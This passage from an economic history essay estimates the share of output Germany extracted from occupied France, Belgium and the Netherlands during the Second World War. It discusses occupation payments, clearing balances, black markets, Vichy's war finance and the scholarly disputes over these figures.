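| 1944 | 739 | 206.3 | 27.9 | 16 | 19 |

The last two columns are rough calculations from the same data. One multiplies the daily charge by the number of days between the armistice of 22 June 1940 and the liberation of Paris on 25 August 1944. The other assumes inflation of 20 per cent a year.

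Payments cover only part of the first and last years, so the rates for those years look too low. The 1940 payments cover about six months, but the GDP figure covers all twelve, including the spring, when France was still producing for its own war effort. If output was spread evenly over the year, France paid 37 per cent of what it produced after the armistice. The rate was therefore about the same from the armistice to the end of 1942, although the annual figures appear to double between 1940 and 1941.

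For 1944 the same adjustment gives 43 per cent instead of 27.9, and even that is probably too low. Recorded GDP rose by half between 1943 and 1944, from 493 to 739 billion francs. Real output can hardly have grown while France was a battlefield, so the increase must come mainly from prices and wages, which rose fast after the liberation, when France had stopped paying. The calculation therefore understates the burden, because it divides payments made before the liberation by output valued partly at the higher prices that followed. In francs, the monthly payments were higher in 1944 than in 1943.

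French payments to Germany did jump in 1943, at least in money. After the defeat at Stalingrad, Germany wanted more from France, and French output was still falling. The higher levy of December 1942 explains part of the increase, and the growth of clearing explains about as much. The levy rose from 27 to 37 per cent of GDP, and France's other payments rose from about 10 to 18 per cent.

The series records payments when France made them rather than when Germany spent the money. The 35.2 billion francs that German buyers spent from the occupation account in 1940 came to only about 16 per cent of French output after the armistice. Over a longer period the two measures nearly agree. Spending from the account up to the end of 1943, plus the clearing debt at that date, comes to 609 billion francs, against 656 billion in the series. The yearly rates for 1940 and 1941 therefore overstate what Germany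 took at the time, but the total is sound.

Occhino and colleagues converted each year's payments into 1939 francs using the official retail price index, and the five-year total came to 479 billion francs, or 111 per cent of France's GDP in 1939. They chose 1939 because employment was relatively high that year, and they point out that this makes the burden look smaller than a wartime base would. But official prices probably understated inflation, so the francs paid in 1943 and 1944 were worth less than the conversion assumes, and 111 per cent is probably somewhat too high.

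The total of 111 per cent averages about 27 per cent of pre-war GDP a year over the fifty months from the armistice to the liberation of Paris. White can therefore write both that Germany extracted over a quarter of French GDP annually and that it had over half of GDP at its disposal in 1943.

Earlier victors had demanded much less. White estimates that France paid reparations of 18 to 21 per cent of one year's GDP after Waterloo and 25 per cent after 1871. The reparations the Allies demanded from Germany after the First World War came to 83 per cent by the best estimate, and Germany defaulted. But countries fighting for themselves have raised more. Occhino and colleagues estimate that the United States spent 188 per cent of its pre-war GDP on the Second World War, and that France, which could then borrow abroad, spent 251 per cent on the First.

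White also gives a total of 147 per cent, which includes booty. The additional 36 points are much less reliable. They come from Milward's estimate that Germany seized goods worth 154 billion francs of 1938, a third of which was military equipment. France had built this equipment in earlier years, so it does not belong in a share of annual output. The rest came to about 100 billion francs, or RM 5 billion at the official rate. The Berlin tally, which left out French weapons, puts booty for all of Europe at only RM 1 billion. Because these estimates differ so widely, the true value of the booty is unknown, and 111 per cent, which excludes it, is the better figure to use.

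Like the Berlin tally, these figures undervalue labour, so even the highest rates understate what Germany took. A French prisoner of war's absence lowered French GDP, but the payments do not include the value of his work on a German farm. Prisoners of war made up 739,000 of the 1.4 million French people working in Germany in the autumn of 1943.

### Output hidden from the statisticians

Official GDP figures are based on what producers declare. Under the occupation, producers had good reason to declare less, because the authorities rationed raw materials, fixed prices and requisitioned goods. A farmer could sell an undeclared pig for several times the official price.

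Suppose a French farmer sells an unrecorded pig to a German buying agent for 8,000 francs (an invented price). The money comes out of the occupation account, so it counts as a payment to Germany, but the pig isn't counted in French output. The calculated extraction rate therefore rises, even though France produced more than its statistics recorded.

White reports that the French black market may have been as large as 15 to 20 per cent of GDP. Adding 15 per cent to official output in 1943 raises it from 493 to 567 billion francs and lowers the extraction rate from 55.5 to 48 per cent. Adding 20 per cent raises output to 592 billion and lowers the rate to 46 per cent. The same adjustments lower the 1941 rate from 36.8 per cent to 31 or 32 per cent. They also put French output in 1943 at 34 to 37 per cent below its 1939 level, compared with 45 per cent in the official figures.

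The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of the black market, which in turn depends on the prices used to value the goods. If a hidden ham sold for eight times the official price, it adds eight times as much to GDP when valued at the black-market price instead of the official one. White calls the black market difficult to measure and does not say which prices the range of 15 to 20 per cent is based on. If it is based on black-market prices, the quantity of hidden goods was much smaller than the range suggests.

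High prices also inflate the payments. The research office estimated that the 196 billion francs Germany spent from the occupation account in 1943 bought goods worth 152 billion at official prices. Adding 91 billion for clearing and the smaller items brings the goods and services Germany obtained to about 243 billion francs. That is 49 per cent of official GDP, or 41 to 43 per cent if one also allows for hidden output. These percentages are rough, but both corrections lower the rate. France probably gave up somewhat more than two-fifths of its output in 1943, rather than the 55.5 per cent that the official figures imply.

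Using the pre-war output of 1939 as the base also prevents hidden output from affecting the 111 per cent figure, because there was no black market of comparable size then.

### Belgium

*A Small Nation in the Turmoil of the Second World War*, by Van der Wee and Verbreyt (2009), traces Belgium's occupation costs and clearing credits through the records of the National Bank. The German military government demanded an advance of 3 billion Belgian francs by 20 August 1940 and another 2.5 billion in November. It then charged 1 billion a month from February 1941, and 1.5 billion a month from October 1941 until the liberation in September 1944.

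| Billion Belgian francs | Occupation costs | Growth of clearing balance | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 6.4 |
| 1941 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 19.2 |
| 1942 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 34.5 |
| 1943 | 18.0 | 23.9 | 41.9 |
| 1944, to the liberation | 12.0 | 13.8 | 25.8 |
| Total | 66.0 | 61.8 | 127.8 |

The first column adds up the monthly charges, and the second shows how much the Belgian credit in Berlin grew each year. The burden measured by occupation costs alone stopped growing at the end of 1941, but with clearing included it more than doubled between 1941 and 1943. In 1943 Belgium lent Germany more through clearing than it paid in occupation costs. The National Bank also redeemed nearly 3.6 billion francs of the German army's occupation notes.

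These Belgian records agree well with the German tally. They total about 112 billion francs up to March 1944, or RM 8.9 billion at the official rate of 12.50 francs to the mark. The research office, which used its own exchange rates, arrived at RM 9.3 billion.

Whether a payment was counted as occupation costs or clearing depended partly on bargaining among Belgians. Oscar Plisnier, the senior official at the finance ministry, had to find the money for occupation costs, so he wanted to shift as much as he could into clearing. The bankers who had founded the Emissiebank had to finance clearing, and wanted it to cover only genuine trade. They objected most to paying for German purchases on the black market. In November 1942 the Germans offered an exchange. They moved military, political and black-market purchases from clearing to occupation costs, and made room for them by moving the army's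 postal transfers and the purchases of troops in transit to clearing. During the dispute one of the bankers, A.-E. Janssen, remarked that "the shit bin has been moved". Belgium paid as much as before, so only the sum of occupation costs and clearing shows how much was taken.

Belgian experts at the ministry, the National Bank and the Société Générale, the country's largest holding company, estimated that German troops in Belgium cost at most 400 million francs a month. Germany charged Belgium two and a half times that amount in early 1941 and nearly four times by the end of the year. Even the heads of the military government in Brussels thought the charge excessive, but Berlin overruled them.

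Services accounted for a third of the final clearing balance, some 20 billion francs. This amount grew in 1943 and 1944 mostly because of the wages of Belgians conscripted to work in Germany, France and the Netherlands. They earned this money abroad, so it was part of Belgium's national income but not of its domestic output. Dividing the whole balance by GDP would therefore overstate how much of Belgium's own production Germany took.

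The Belgian total is hard to express as a share of pre-war output because measures of wartime inflation differ widely. Official prices rose only moderately, but a basket of necessities bought partly at official and partly at black-market prices cost more than nine times as much in August 1944 as in April 1940. Adjusted for official prices, payments were far heavier in 1943 than in 1941, but judged by the cost of the basket, much of that increase could be inflation.

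Comparing the occupier's share of public spending in Belgium and France avoids these problems, because each country's payments and spending are in francs of the same years. Van der Wee and Verbreyt find that 61.5 per cent of all spending by the Belgian state and the Emissiebank went to the occupier in the last years of the occupation. For France, the accounts of Occhino and colleagues put the share at 67 per cent in 1943 and 49 per cent in 1944, or 58 per cent for the two years together. German demands therefore crowded out ordinary public spending to about the same extent in both countries.

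Belgian industry was already depressed in the first year of the occupation. In June 1941, when Dutch industry was booming, the banker Alexandre Galopin proposed raising Belgian industrial production from 60 to 80 per cent of its pre-war level.

### The Netherlands

Relative to 1939 GDP, the occupier took more from the Netherlands than from France. Klemann, in *'Belangrijke gebeurtenissen vonden niet plaats...'* ("Important events did not take place"), puts Dutch withdrawals between 1940 and 1945 at 8.4 billion guilders in 1939 prices, or 1.4 times the country's 1939 GDP. The French figure is 1.11 times.

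Length of occupation explains most of this difference. Germany held parts of the Netherlands for five years, so the Dutch total of 140 per cent of pre-war GDP averages 28 per cent a year, hardly more than France's 27 per cent. The rate before the autumn of 1944 was probably higher, because that autumn the Allies freed the south and the economy in the rest of the country collapsed. If Germany had taken the full 140 per cent by September 1944, the rate would have been 32 or 33 per cent a year.

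Some of Germany's early purchases came from existing stocks rather than current output. Dutch firms and government offices had built up large stocks before the invasion because they remembered the shortages of the First World War. The textile office had helped the industry double its stock of raw cotton to 27,000 tonnes. Before the end of 1940, two-thirds of the country's raw cotton and cotton yarn had gone to Germany, most of it already woven into cloth. In the first year Germany also took 160,000 tonnes of iron and steel and enough oil products to cover its own needs for 100 days. Klemann values these and many other deliveries from stock at 300 million guilders, about 5 per cent of a year's GDP. The chocolate maker Droste sold the Germans cocoa beans with a book value of 166,000 guilders for 260,000, but could not buy more beans. Germany could take such stocks only once, so it could not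 have kept up the first year's rate.

Herman de Jong, who recalculated Dutch industrial output for 1913 to 1965, found that up to 1943 it had held up better than the figures of the national statistical office (CBS) suggested. Historians had long assumed that the Dutch economy slumped as soon as the Germans arrived, and the CBS figures showed industrial production collapsing quickly. But firms had many reasons to keep information from officials, and a ministry note of 1944 remarked that most employers were reluctant to provide any. De Jong's main source was still the production statistics that the CBS had collected. For 1944 and 1945 the CBS fell back on crude physical indicators. De Jong dismissed these estimates as a shot in the dark and gave no figures of his own for the two years.

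To avoid relying on those statistics, Klemann estimated industrial output from the incomes it generated, which he pieced together from employment, wages, taxes and profits. In principle, total production, spending and income in an economy should be equal. Measuring production would have meant using CBS figures again. Spending could not be measured because historians knew how much money the Germans had withdrawn but only vaguely what they had spent it on, and had no figures for illegal consumption or for investment.

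He found that Dutch employment, profits and investment rose, as elsewhere in the occupied West, until 1942, when every indicator began to fall. In a later article, *Did the German Occupation (1940–1945) Ruin Dutch Industry?* (2008), he wrote that industry began to decline only after the end of 1941 and called the first year and a half of the occupation the best in a decade. The German market, which had been hard to enter since 1931, had reopened, and German orders poured in. The boom could not last, because imports of industrial raw materials fell by 80 per cent in weight between 1938 and 1943.

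Klemann's industrial series covers only legal output. Factories also employed people illegally, used unregistered materials and kept profits off the books, and he could not estimate how much they produced this way. Some historians tried to infer the size of the black market from the growth of the money supply. This failed because much of the new money sat idle under price controls, and nobody could tell how much was spent illegally without knowing the volume of the trade or its prices. The estimate for farming is firmer: Scherner and White cite Klemann and Kudryashov's finding that clandestine production made up 20 to 25 per cent of Dutch agricultural output. People therefore ate better than their official rations alone would have allowed, at least until the famine in the last winter of the war.

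These reconstructions are disputed. Buyst and Lefebvre (2004), in *De Nederlandse economie tijdens de Tweede Wereldoorlog bekeken vanuit een Vlaams/Belgisch perspectief*, reviewed Klemann's book on the Dutch economy of 1938 to 1948 and found serious flaws in the methods behind some of the figures, including those for real wages. Klemann, in *Reaction to Buyst and Lefebvre*, defended a new series for national income that shows only a very limited decline. The two sides also disagreed about how to calculate the income still available to the Dutch from national income. This calculation matters because a country can produce almost as much as before and still be much poorer if an occupier takes a third of it.

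The dispute hardly affects the 140 per cent, which depends on payments, prices and the GDP of 1939. It does affect the share of wartime output. Suppose that Dutch output during the occupation averaged a quarter below its 1939 level. Then 28 per cent of pre-war GDP a year was 37 per cent of what the country was actually producing. If hidden production kept the true fall to 14 per cent, the share was 33 per cent. (Both declines are assumptions, chosen to show the size of the effect.)

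### The three countries compared

France supplied about half of everything Germany took from occupied western Europe, but Liberman's average extraction rates, as reported by Occhino and colleagues, are lower for France than for Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway. The Berlin tally also implies that Germany took less per person from France than from Belgium or the Netherlands. Up to March 1944, it had taken about RM 880 per person from France, RM 1,100 from Belgium and RM 1,350 from the Netherlands, assuming populations of roughly 40 million, 8.4 million and 8.9 million. These amounts differed much more than prewar incomes did.

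The tally also allows a rough estimate for Belgium as a share of pre-war GDP. Germany took about a quarter more per head from Belgium than from France. If the two countries had been equally rich, the French figure of 111 per cent would imply about 140 per cent of a year's GDP for Belgium. The same method gives 170 per cent for the Netherlands, well above Klemann's 140, partly because the Dutch were richer than the French. It may therefore exaggerate the Belgian share too, so the estimate can be no more precise than a range of 110 to 140 per cent.

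| | France | Belgium | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total taken, % of one year's pre-war GDP | 111 (Occhino and colleagues) | 110–140 (rough estimate) | 140 (Klemann) |
| The same, per year of occupation | 27 | 26–33 | 28 |
| Taken per inhabitant to March 1944, RM | 880 | 1,100 | 1,350 |
| Liberman's average rates | lowest of the three | above France | above France |

Liberman's ranking fits the totals and the amounts per head better than the yearly rates, which are almost the same for France and the Netherlands. The Dutch yearly rate includes the last winter of the war, when little was left to take. Without that winter, the Dutch rate would be clearly higher, as Liberman found.

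Measured against wartime output, France may have paid a larger share than the Netherlands. Between the armistice and the liberation, France paid about 43 per cent of its official GDP, or 36 to 37 per cent after the correction for hidden output. The Dutch share was 33 to 37 per cent on the assumptions above, and lower if Klemann is right that national income barely fell. French output fell so steeply that Germany could take a larger share of it than of Dutch output and still receive less relative to the size of each economy when Germany conquered it.

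## How France raised the money, and whether it could have paid more

Germany set the amount and left Vichy to raise the money. From 1940 to 1944 the French state met about 30 per cent of its spending from taxes, 36 per cent by selling bonds and bills, and 34 per cent with new money from the Banque de France. These shares cover the whole budget, including ordinary spending, as the yearly figures from Occhino and colleagues show, although White applies them to the payments to Germany.

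| | Ordinary spending (billion francs) | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Taxes, % of both | Debt, % | New money, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 203.6 | 81.6 | 25 | 27 | 44 |
| 1941 | 120.8 | 144.3 | 30 | 35 | 34 |
| 1942 | 133.2 | 156.7 | 36 | 26 | 40 |
| 1943 | 135.3 | 273.6 | 30 | 35 | 38 |
| 1944 | 212.8 | 206.3 | 30 | 53 | 15 |

Taxes brought in about 500 billion francs over the five years, while ordinary spending came to 806 billion. That spending includes the cost of France's own war in 1940, but even from 1941 to 1943 taxes covered only 78 per cent of ordinary spending. If taxes went first to ordinary spending such as schools, police and pensions, Vichy borrowed or printed all the money it gave Germany.

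Vichy tried to tax more. A 1942 reform ended exemptions for farmers, and the yield of the tax on farm profits rose from some 30 million francs to over a billion. Rates reached 16 per cent on wages, 21 per cent on business profits and 30 to 41 per cent on interest. Revenue rose from 14 per cent of official GDP in 1939 to 25 per cent in 1943, but GDP was shrinking, so revenue hardly changed in constant prices. The regime was also careful not to upset its conservative supporters, and it cut the inheritance tax in November 1940.

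### Closing the circuit

Vichy's finance ministers, Yves Bouthillier and then Pierre Cathala, remembered the inflation of the 1920s and feared it would happen again. When Germany spent francs, their policy, the *politique de circuit*, was to bring the money back to the state before it could push up prices.

The lorry manufacturer, for example, pays his workers from the million francs that the Banque de France has created. Rationing leaves them little to buy, so they put their unspent wages in a savings bank. The savings bank buys government bonds, and the Treasury uses the proceeds to repay the Banque de France. The repayment cancels the new francs, and the state now owes the money to savers instead of to its central bank.

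France froze wages by law in November 1939, and Vichy confirmed the freeze on wages and prices after the defeat. General rationing followed in September 1940. The freeze held wages down better than prices. Michel Mitzakis, whom Occhino and colleagues cite, estimated that by 1944 wages had risen by 60 per cent and official prices by 150 per cent, so at official prices an hour's pay bought over a third less than before the war.

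Vichy wanted people to hold bonds that paid about 3 per cent while official prices rose by about 20 per cent a year. After a year, 100 francs in bonds had grown to 103 but bought only what 86 francs had bought before. Few people with a free choice would have accepted this, so the authorities closed off the alternatives. Rules of June 1941 required banks to put their surplus funds into short-term government paper, which rose from a third of their portfolios in 1938 to 90 per cent at the end of 1943. The Paris stock exchange reopened in October 1940 for bonds only. When share trading resumed in March 1941, prices could rise by at most 3 per cent a day, and from April by at most 1 per cent. The authorities capped dividends, taxed share purchases at 5 per cent and at first took a third of the gain on any share sold within a year. Investors bought shares anyway, and the Germans sold securities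 taken from Jewish owners to bring prices down. Both finance ministers maintained after the war that neither the banks nor the public had felt coerced.

Money leaked out of the circuit through the black market, where people dealt in cash. Vichy required cheques for payments above 3,000 francs, with limited success. In the autumn of 1943, after the Allies bombed Nantes, savers moved money from their bank accounts into shares, gold and foreign currency, and the Banque de France had to buy securities to prevent a banking panic.

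Vichy's efforts to fight inflation also helped Germany, because they preserved what the levy could buy. Occhino and colleagues note that Vichy could have undermined the exploitation by letting prices rise, but that its ministers ruled this out because they expected to live in a German-run Europe and wanted a sound currency there. How much France would have saved through inflation is uncertain, since Germany could have responded by raising the levy.

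### American war finance and earlier reparations

The United States also used price controls, rationing and bond drives in the Second World War, but it relied more on taxes (48 per cent) and less on debt (31 per cent) and new money (21 per cent). Its task was easier because it could fight the war with additional output. Its real output grew by 72 per cent between 1940 and 1945, according to Broadberry and Harrison, while consumption did not grow. Vichy had to take Germany's share out of a shrinking total. In the First World War, France had covered 83 per cent of its spending with debt and only 4 per cent with taxes, but at that time it could borrow abroad.

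Access to foreign loans also separates Vichy's payments from earlier reparations. A country that borrows the whole sum abroad can spread the loss over generations. To keep the debt from growing faster than the economy, it must pay each year a share of its GDP equal to

b = (r − n) × D / ((1 + n) × Y)

where r is the interest rate, n the growth rate of the economy, D the debt and Y a year's GDP. With interest at 4.4 per cent, growth at 2 per cent and a debt of 111 per cent of GDP, b is 0.024 × 1.11 / 1.02, or 2.6 per cent.

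| | Sum, % of one year's GDP | Yearly cost if borrowed abroad, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1815–19 | 18–21 | 1.2–1.4 |
| France, 1871 | 25 | 0.7 |
| Germany, 1923–31 | 83 | 2.5 |
| France, 1940–44 | 111 | 2.6 |

France borrowed partly abroad after 1815 and 1871 and paid off both indemnities early. White finds in *Making the French Pay* that the reparations after Napoleon still cost the country a good deal of output and consumption, but they had an end date, and paying them restored France's place among the great powers. Weimar Germany borrowed more abroad than it paid and then defaulted, so it never bore the 2.5 per cent. Vichy's 2.6 per cent was also hypothetical, because nobody abroad would lend to it and it had to hand over the whole sum within about fifty months. Its payments also had no end date, because Hitler refused to consider a peace treaty before the war was over.

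### A model of the occupied economy

Occhino and colleagues used a growth model to estimate what this did to French households. The model is a set of equations in which households choose how much to work, consume and save. They compared the path of an undisturbed economy with the path under the occupation's policies.

All households in the model are identical and know the future. In each year a household's satisfaction is

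u = a ln(c) + (1 − a) ln(m) + ψ ln(l)

where c is consumption, m the real value of its money, l its leisure, and a and ψ are weights. The logarithms mean that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the one before. Households value next year's satisfaction at 98 per cent of this year's. They divide their time between work (n) and leisure, after subtracting the time (d) that France lost because Germany held prisoners of war and drafted workers:

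n + l = 1 − d

Firms produce output (y) from capital (k) and labour, with a technology (A) that improves by 2 per cent a year:

y = k^0.33 × (A × n)^0.67

A tenth of the capital wears out each year, and investment (i) adds to the rest. Output goes to consumption, investment, net exports (x) and government spending (g):

y = c + i + x + g

The payments to Germany and Vichy's ordinary spending are both part of g. The state must cover g and the payments on its old debt with taxes, new bonds and new money.

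Suppose an economy produces 100, of which it consumes 65, invests 25 and spends 10 on government. If a conqueror takes 27 while output and government spending stay the same, 63 remains for consumption and investment instead of 90. Households protect their consumption by letting machines wear out, so they have less capital when the occupation ends and produce less for years afterwards.

Occhino and colleagues put the French labour force at 16.4 million before the war and 14.1 million in 1940, after the annexation of Alsace-Lorraine, the war deaths and the capture of prisoners. They assume a low peacetime tax rate of 11 per cent and state spending of only 10 per cent of GDP, roughly as before 1914, because Vichy's leaders wanted to return to a smaller state.

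When the market sets wages, the model does not reproduce the slump, because households that lose income to the state work more to make up for it and output hardly falls. Occhino's team therefore added wage controls. They set the real wage in the war years as a weighted average, with three-quarters of the weight on the controlled wage, which fell by 40 per cent between 1939 and 1944, and one-quarter on the wage that a free market would have set. At this lower wage people work less, and output falls by nearly as much as in the official statistics.

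The model is weakest in explaining why output fell. Its equations leave out coal, raw materials and transport, so output can fall steeply only if people refuse to work for low pay. Yet the same paper cites Liberman's view that a shortage of raw materials caused the decline. It also cites figures by the economist Thomas Piketty in which labour's share of national income rose from 70 per cent in 1940 to 87 per cent in 1943, whereas the production equation fixes it at 67 per cent. If employers had been paying workers less than they produced, profits' share should have risen. It fell instead, as one would expect if firms lacked materials.

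### The loss to French households

The results are stated as the extra consumption households would need every year for twenty years to make up for the war.

| Policy | Loss, % of yearly consumption over twenty years |
|---|---|
| Government spending, including payments to Germany | 16.3 |
| Prisoners of war and labour draft | 3.1 |
| Wage and price controls | 2.5 |
| Higher taxes | 1.1 |
| Net exports | −0.6 |
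| Money growth | −1.0 |
| All policies together | 20.0 |

The separate losses do not add up to the total because the policies affect one another. In the abstract of the 2006 working paper, Occhino and colleagues wrote that the occupation payments required a 16 per cent reduction of consumption for twenty years. Much of this loss fell in the war years, and the model spreads it over two decades to express it as one number, so the figure does not mean that the French consumed 16 per cent less until 1960. The total loss is 54 per cent if spread over five years and 7 per cent if spread over an infinite future. The 16 per cent also includes Vichy's own spending, so it somewhat overstates the loss from the payments alone.

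The abstract of the published article no longer gives the figure. Occhino and colleagues instead describe "a severe cut in consumption" and call their results "lower bound estimates". White, drawing on the article, later gave 53.7 and 19.9 per cent as the yearly cost of paying down the post-war debt over five or twenty years. In the working paper, the same numbers are the cost of the wartime policies before any debt reduction. The working paper's label is more likely to be right, because the costs of the separate policies in the table nearly add up to the total. Since the sources disagree about what the percentages measure, the published wording is a safer guide than the exact figures.

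The estimates are low because the model leaves out most of what made the occupation hard, including looting, uncertainty, the pressure on savers to hold bonds, and poor households that could not afford the black market. It also assumes that workers got back, as a lump sum, whatever wage controls took from them. In one respect the model overstates the loss, because it treats every franc Germany spent as goods lost, although francs spent on the black market bought few goods. A very large loss seems plausible, given that official rations fell from 2,500 calories a day in 1939 to 1,200 at the lowest point, and that the meat ration at the end of the war was 18 per cent of pre-war consumption.

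The French state owed 423 billion francs in 1939 and 1,334 billion at the end of the war. White puts the latter at 216 per cent of GDP, but dividing it by the official GDP of 1944 gives 181 per cent, a figure that also appears in the working paper. In the model, a state with pre-1914 taxes and spending can carry a debt of only 86 per cent of GDP. To get back to that level, France would have needed a special levy worth 97 per cent of a year's GDP, spread over five years. If Germany had won at the end of 1942, the levy would still have been 88 per cent. Vichy could also have doubled or tripled peacetime taxes. With tax rates of 30 per cent for twenty years, the total loss rises from 20 to 27 per cent of consumption.

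Investors at first expected to be repaid, and until early 1943 they paid similar prices for Vichy's bonds and those of the pre-war republic. After the liberation, France chose to reduce the real value of its debt through inflation. Retail prices rose by 49 to 58 per cent in each year from 1945 to 1948, and the principal of a bond held through those four years lost four-fifths of its purchasing power. Much of the levy therefore fell, after the Germans had left, on savers who had been allowed few other investments.

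### Whether France had reached its limit

The Wilson Quarterly's *France Under Nazi Rule* (2008) quotes the published article's conclusion that the payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact".

In the working paper, Occhino and colleagues asked whether higher wartime taxes could have covered the payments France actually made. They did not calculate the largest sum France could have paid. Revenue rises with tax rates up to a point and then falls, because people work and invest less. Even the rates that raised the most revenue, 57 per cent on both labour and capital, would have fallen slightly short of covering the payments. Those rates would have cut the post-war levy from 97 to 11 per cent of GDP, but raised the loss to households from 20 to 31 per cent of consumption.

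That result depends on the model's assumption that people work much less when their pay falls. Models of this type usually need that assumption to match changes in output, but studies of individual workers find a weak response. If French workers would have kept working under heavier taxes, Vichy could have raised more.

The national accounts also suggest that little was left to take in 1943. Ordinary government spending and payments to Germany came to 83 per cent of official GDP, or about 70 per cent after allowing for hidden output. Some of the ordinary spending, such as pensions and interest, only transferred money within France. But even the major powers put no more than about 70 per cent of their national income into the war, which Broadberry and Harrison consider the limit of what a modern economy could then sustain.

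France could have paid more in 1941. In 1939 francs, it paid about 100 billion that year and 132 billion in 1943, when its economy was smaller. Germany cut the levy in May 1941 partly because it could not spend all the money it was receiving.

Klemann, in his chapter for Broadberry and Harrison, takes nearly the opposite view and singles out France as Germany's failure. By his figures, France contributed RM 955 per inhabitant, the Netherlands RM 1,667 and Norway RM 2,379. He writes that at the Dutch rate France would have paid RM 30 billion more, and occupied Europe's share of Germany's war costs would have risen from 28.6 to 36 per cent.

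The arithmetic is right. The difference of RM 712 per head, multiplied by 42 million people, is RM 29.9 billion, or RM 28.5 billion without the population that Germany annexed. Adding RM 30 billion to the total of RM 118.2 billion gives RM 148.2 billion, which is 35.9 per cent of the war's cost of about RM 413 billion.

But payment per head is a poor measure of what a country can afford. At the Dutch rate, France would have paid 1.75 times as much as it did, or 194 per cent of its 1939 GDP instead of 111 per cent. That would have been 47 per cent of 1939 GDP a year. White reports estimates that French output had fallen by a quarter or a third by 1943, so the Dutch rate would have taken 62 to 70 per cent of that year's output, before Vichy spent anything on France itself.

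If France had instead matched the Dutch share of pre-war GDP, 140 per cent, it would have paid about a quarter more. The extra payment, about RM 10 billion, is a third of Klemann's figure and would have raised the foreign share of Germany's war costs to 31 per cent. Even this slightly overstates the difference between the Dutch and French rates, because the Netherlands was occupied for longer. Higher Dutch incomes explain part of the gap between the two results. The rest presumably comes from exchange rates and differences in what each total includes.

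The two sides also have different economies in mind. The claim that France paid the maximum refers to its shrunken economy under occupation, while Klemann considers the economy France might have had if Germany had supplied it with coal and raw materials. He blames the shortage of these for the low French contribution. France could have been close to its limit in 1943 and still have paid much less than it could have with adequate supplies. Germany's net gain would have been smaller than the difference, though, because the coal would have had to come from supplies its own factories needed.

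## What factories, mines and farms delivered

Payments show what the occupied countries gave up, but not what Germany got for the money. Scherner and White report that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany. Denmark, which Germany at first left under its own government, delivered only about a tenth. By 1943 half of the French workforce worked for the German war effort.

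Scherner and White give no figure for Belgium, but it was probably in the same range as the figures for France and the Netherlands. Germany took more per head from Belgium than from France. A German report of June 1944, cited by Klemann, compared how much of their German orders firms in the three countries had filled. The Dutch had delivered the highest percentage in 17 of 24 industries, and the French had done worst. For Belgian coal and steel, Buyst and Lefebvre recommend Patrick Nefors's *Industriële 'collaboratie' in België* (2000).

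The French prosecutors at Nuremberg gave a breakdown by industry for France in their speeches of January 1946, which are in the transcripts of the Nuremberg Trials Project.

| French industry | Share of output taken by Germany, % |
|---|---|
| Precision parts, heavy steel | 100 |
| Aircraft | 90 |
| Shipbuilding | 79 |
| Building and public works | 75 |
| Motor vehicles | 70 |
| Lime and cement | 68 |
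| Rubber, paint and varnish | 60 |
| Timber for building and furniture | 50 |
| Foundries | 46 |
| Electrical goods | 45 |
| Chemicals | 34 |
| Wool | 28 |
| Industrial leather | 20 |
| Cotton weaving | 15 |

Prosecutors had good reason to choose high figures, and it is hard to believe that a whole industry kept nothing for French customers. The exact numbers are less convincing than the pattern, which is that Germany took most of the goods useful to an army or for construction and a much smaller share of what people wore. The French still kept less than 85 per cent of a normal supply of cotton cloth, because the figures are shares of wartime output and German agents also bought large quantities of textiles on the black market. The prosecutors told the court that the population had gone without textiles altogether.

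Hidden production makes such shares look too high. Klemann found good evidence of hidden production in the leather trade. Dutch tanners got 15 to 20 per cent more leather from a batch of hides than the official norm assumed, because they used damaged pieces they had previously thrown away. Shoemakers saved another 10 to 15 per cent by cutting more carefully. On paper, the trade's allotted materials were enough to match its pre-war output, but that figure was no more than 70 per cent of what it really made. If Germany had taken a hypothetical 40 per cent of the recorded shoes, its share of real output would have been at most 28 per cent. In paint, the hidden margin was smaller, at 5 to 10 per cent.

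### The dispute over arms

In *The Wages of Destruction*, Tooze notes that few finished weapons came from the occupied countries. He concludes that their main direct contribution to German arms production was the millions of workers whom Germany conscripted for its own factories. Jonas Scherner also counts transferred orders, components, materials and consumer goods, and finds that deliveries were much larger and continued for longer than earlier scholars had thought. By this count, countries under German occupation or influence produced or paid for about a quarter to a third of Germany's munitions and materials.

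Tooze and Scherner disagree about how much of the foreign contribution reached the armed forces as goods, but their views overlap. Tooze himself puts the foreign share of the cost of the war at 25 per cent. *Did Raw Material Shortages Decide World War Two?* (2017) lists Scherner among the historians influenced by Tooze's view that Germany never had the resources to win.

A count of finished weapons credits each one to the country that assembled it, so it misses parts supplied by other countries. German arms firms were buying more and more of their parts from suppliers. Pfister (2022), in *Die deutsche Wirtschaft im Zweiten Weltkrieg*, reports that purchased parts and materials rose from 56 per cent of production costs at the aircraft maker Junkers in 1939 to 88 per cent in 1943, and that firms in annexed and occupied countries increasingly joined these supply chains. If French suppliers provided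 a fifth of an aircraft's value, the count would still record the whole aircraft as German. It also misses equipment such as the French-built Metox receivers, which warned U-boats of Allied radar.

Consumer goods also belong in the total, because they freed German workers for war production. In the first year of the war, the number of men making consumer goods for German civilians fell by 43 per cent. Goods from abroad replaced some of what these men had made. From 1943, for example, Dutch furniture makers supplied bombed-out families in German cities, so German carpenters could make ammunition boxes instead.

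Foreign labour was important to Germany, making up 25 per cent of the workforce in industry, 34 per cent in mining and 46 per cent in farming in August 1944. But Scherner and White cite an estimate that all this labour was worth some RM 41 billion, about 10 per cent of what Germany spent on the war. France, Belgium and the Netherlands alone had paid Germany RM 56.4 billion by March 1944. Even if every foreign worker in Germany had come from those three countries, their work would have been worth less than what Germany bought with the three countries' payments.

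In a note to *Did the German Occupation (1940–1945) Ruin Dutch Industry?*, Klemann attributes Tooze's view to a weak grasp of the literature on occupied western Europe. He infers from the bibliography that Tooze read hardly any French and none of the other languages of the occupied countries.

Scherner's count is the better guide to how much conquest contributed to the German war effort, while Tooze's shows that the conquered factories rarely built complete weapons. But Scherner's fraction covers allies and other countries under German influence as well as the occupied ones, and it includes munitions that foreigners paid for but did not make. It therefore overlaps with the financial estimate of a quarter of the cost of the war, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

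### Imports that the customs missed

*Der deutsche Importboom während des Zweiten Weltkriegs* (Scherner, 2012) re-estimates Germany's wartime trade and finds a large deficit, whereas the official figures show a balance.

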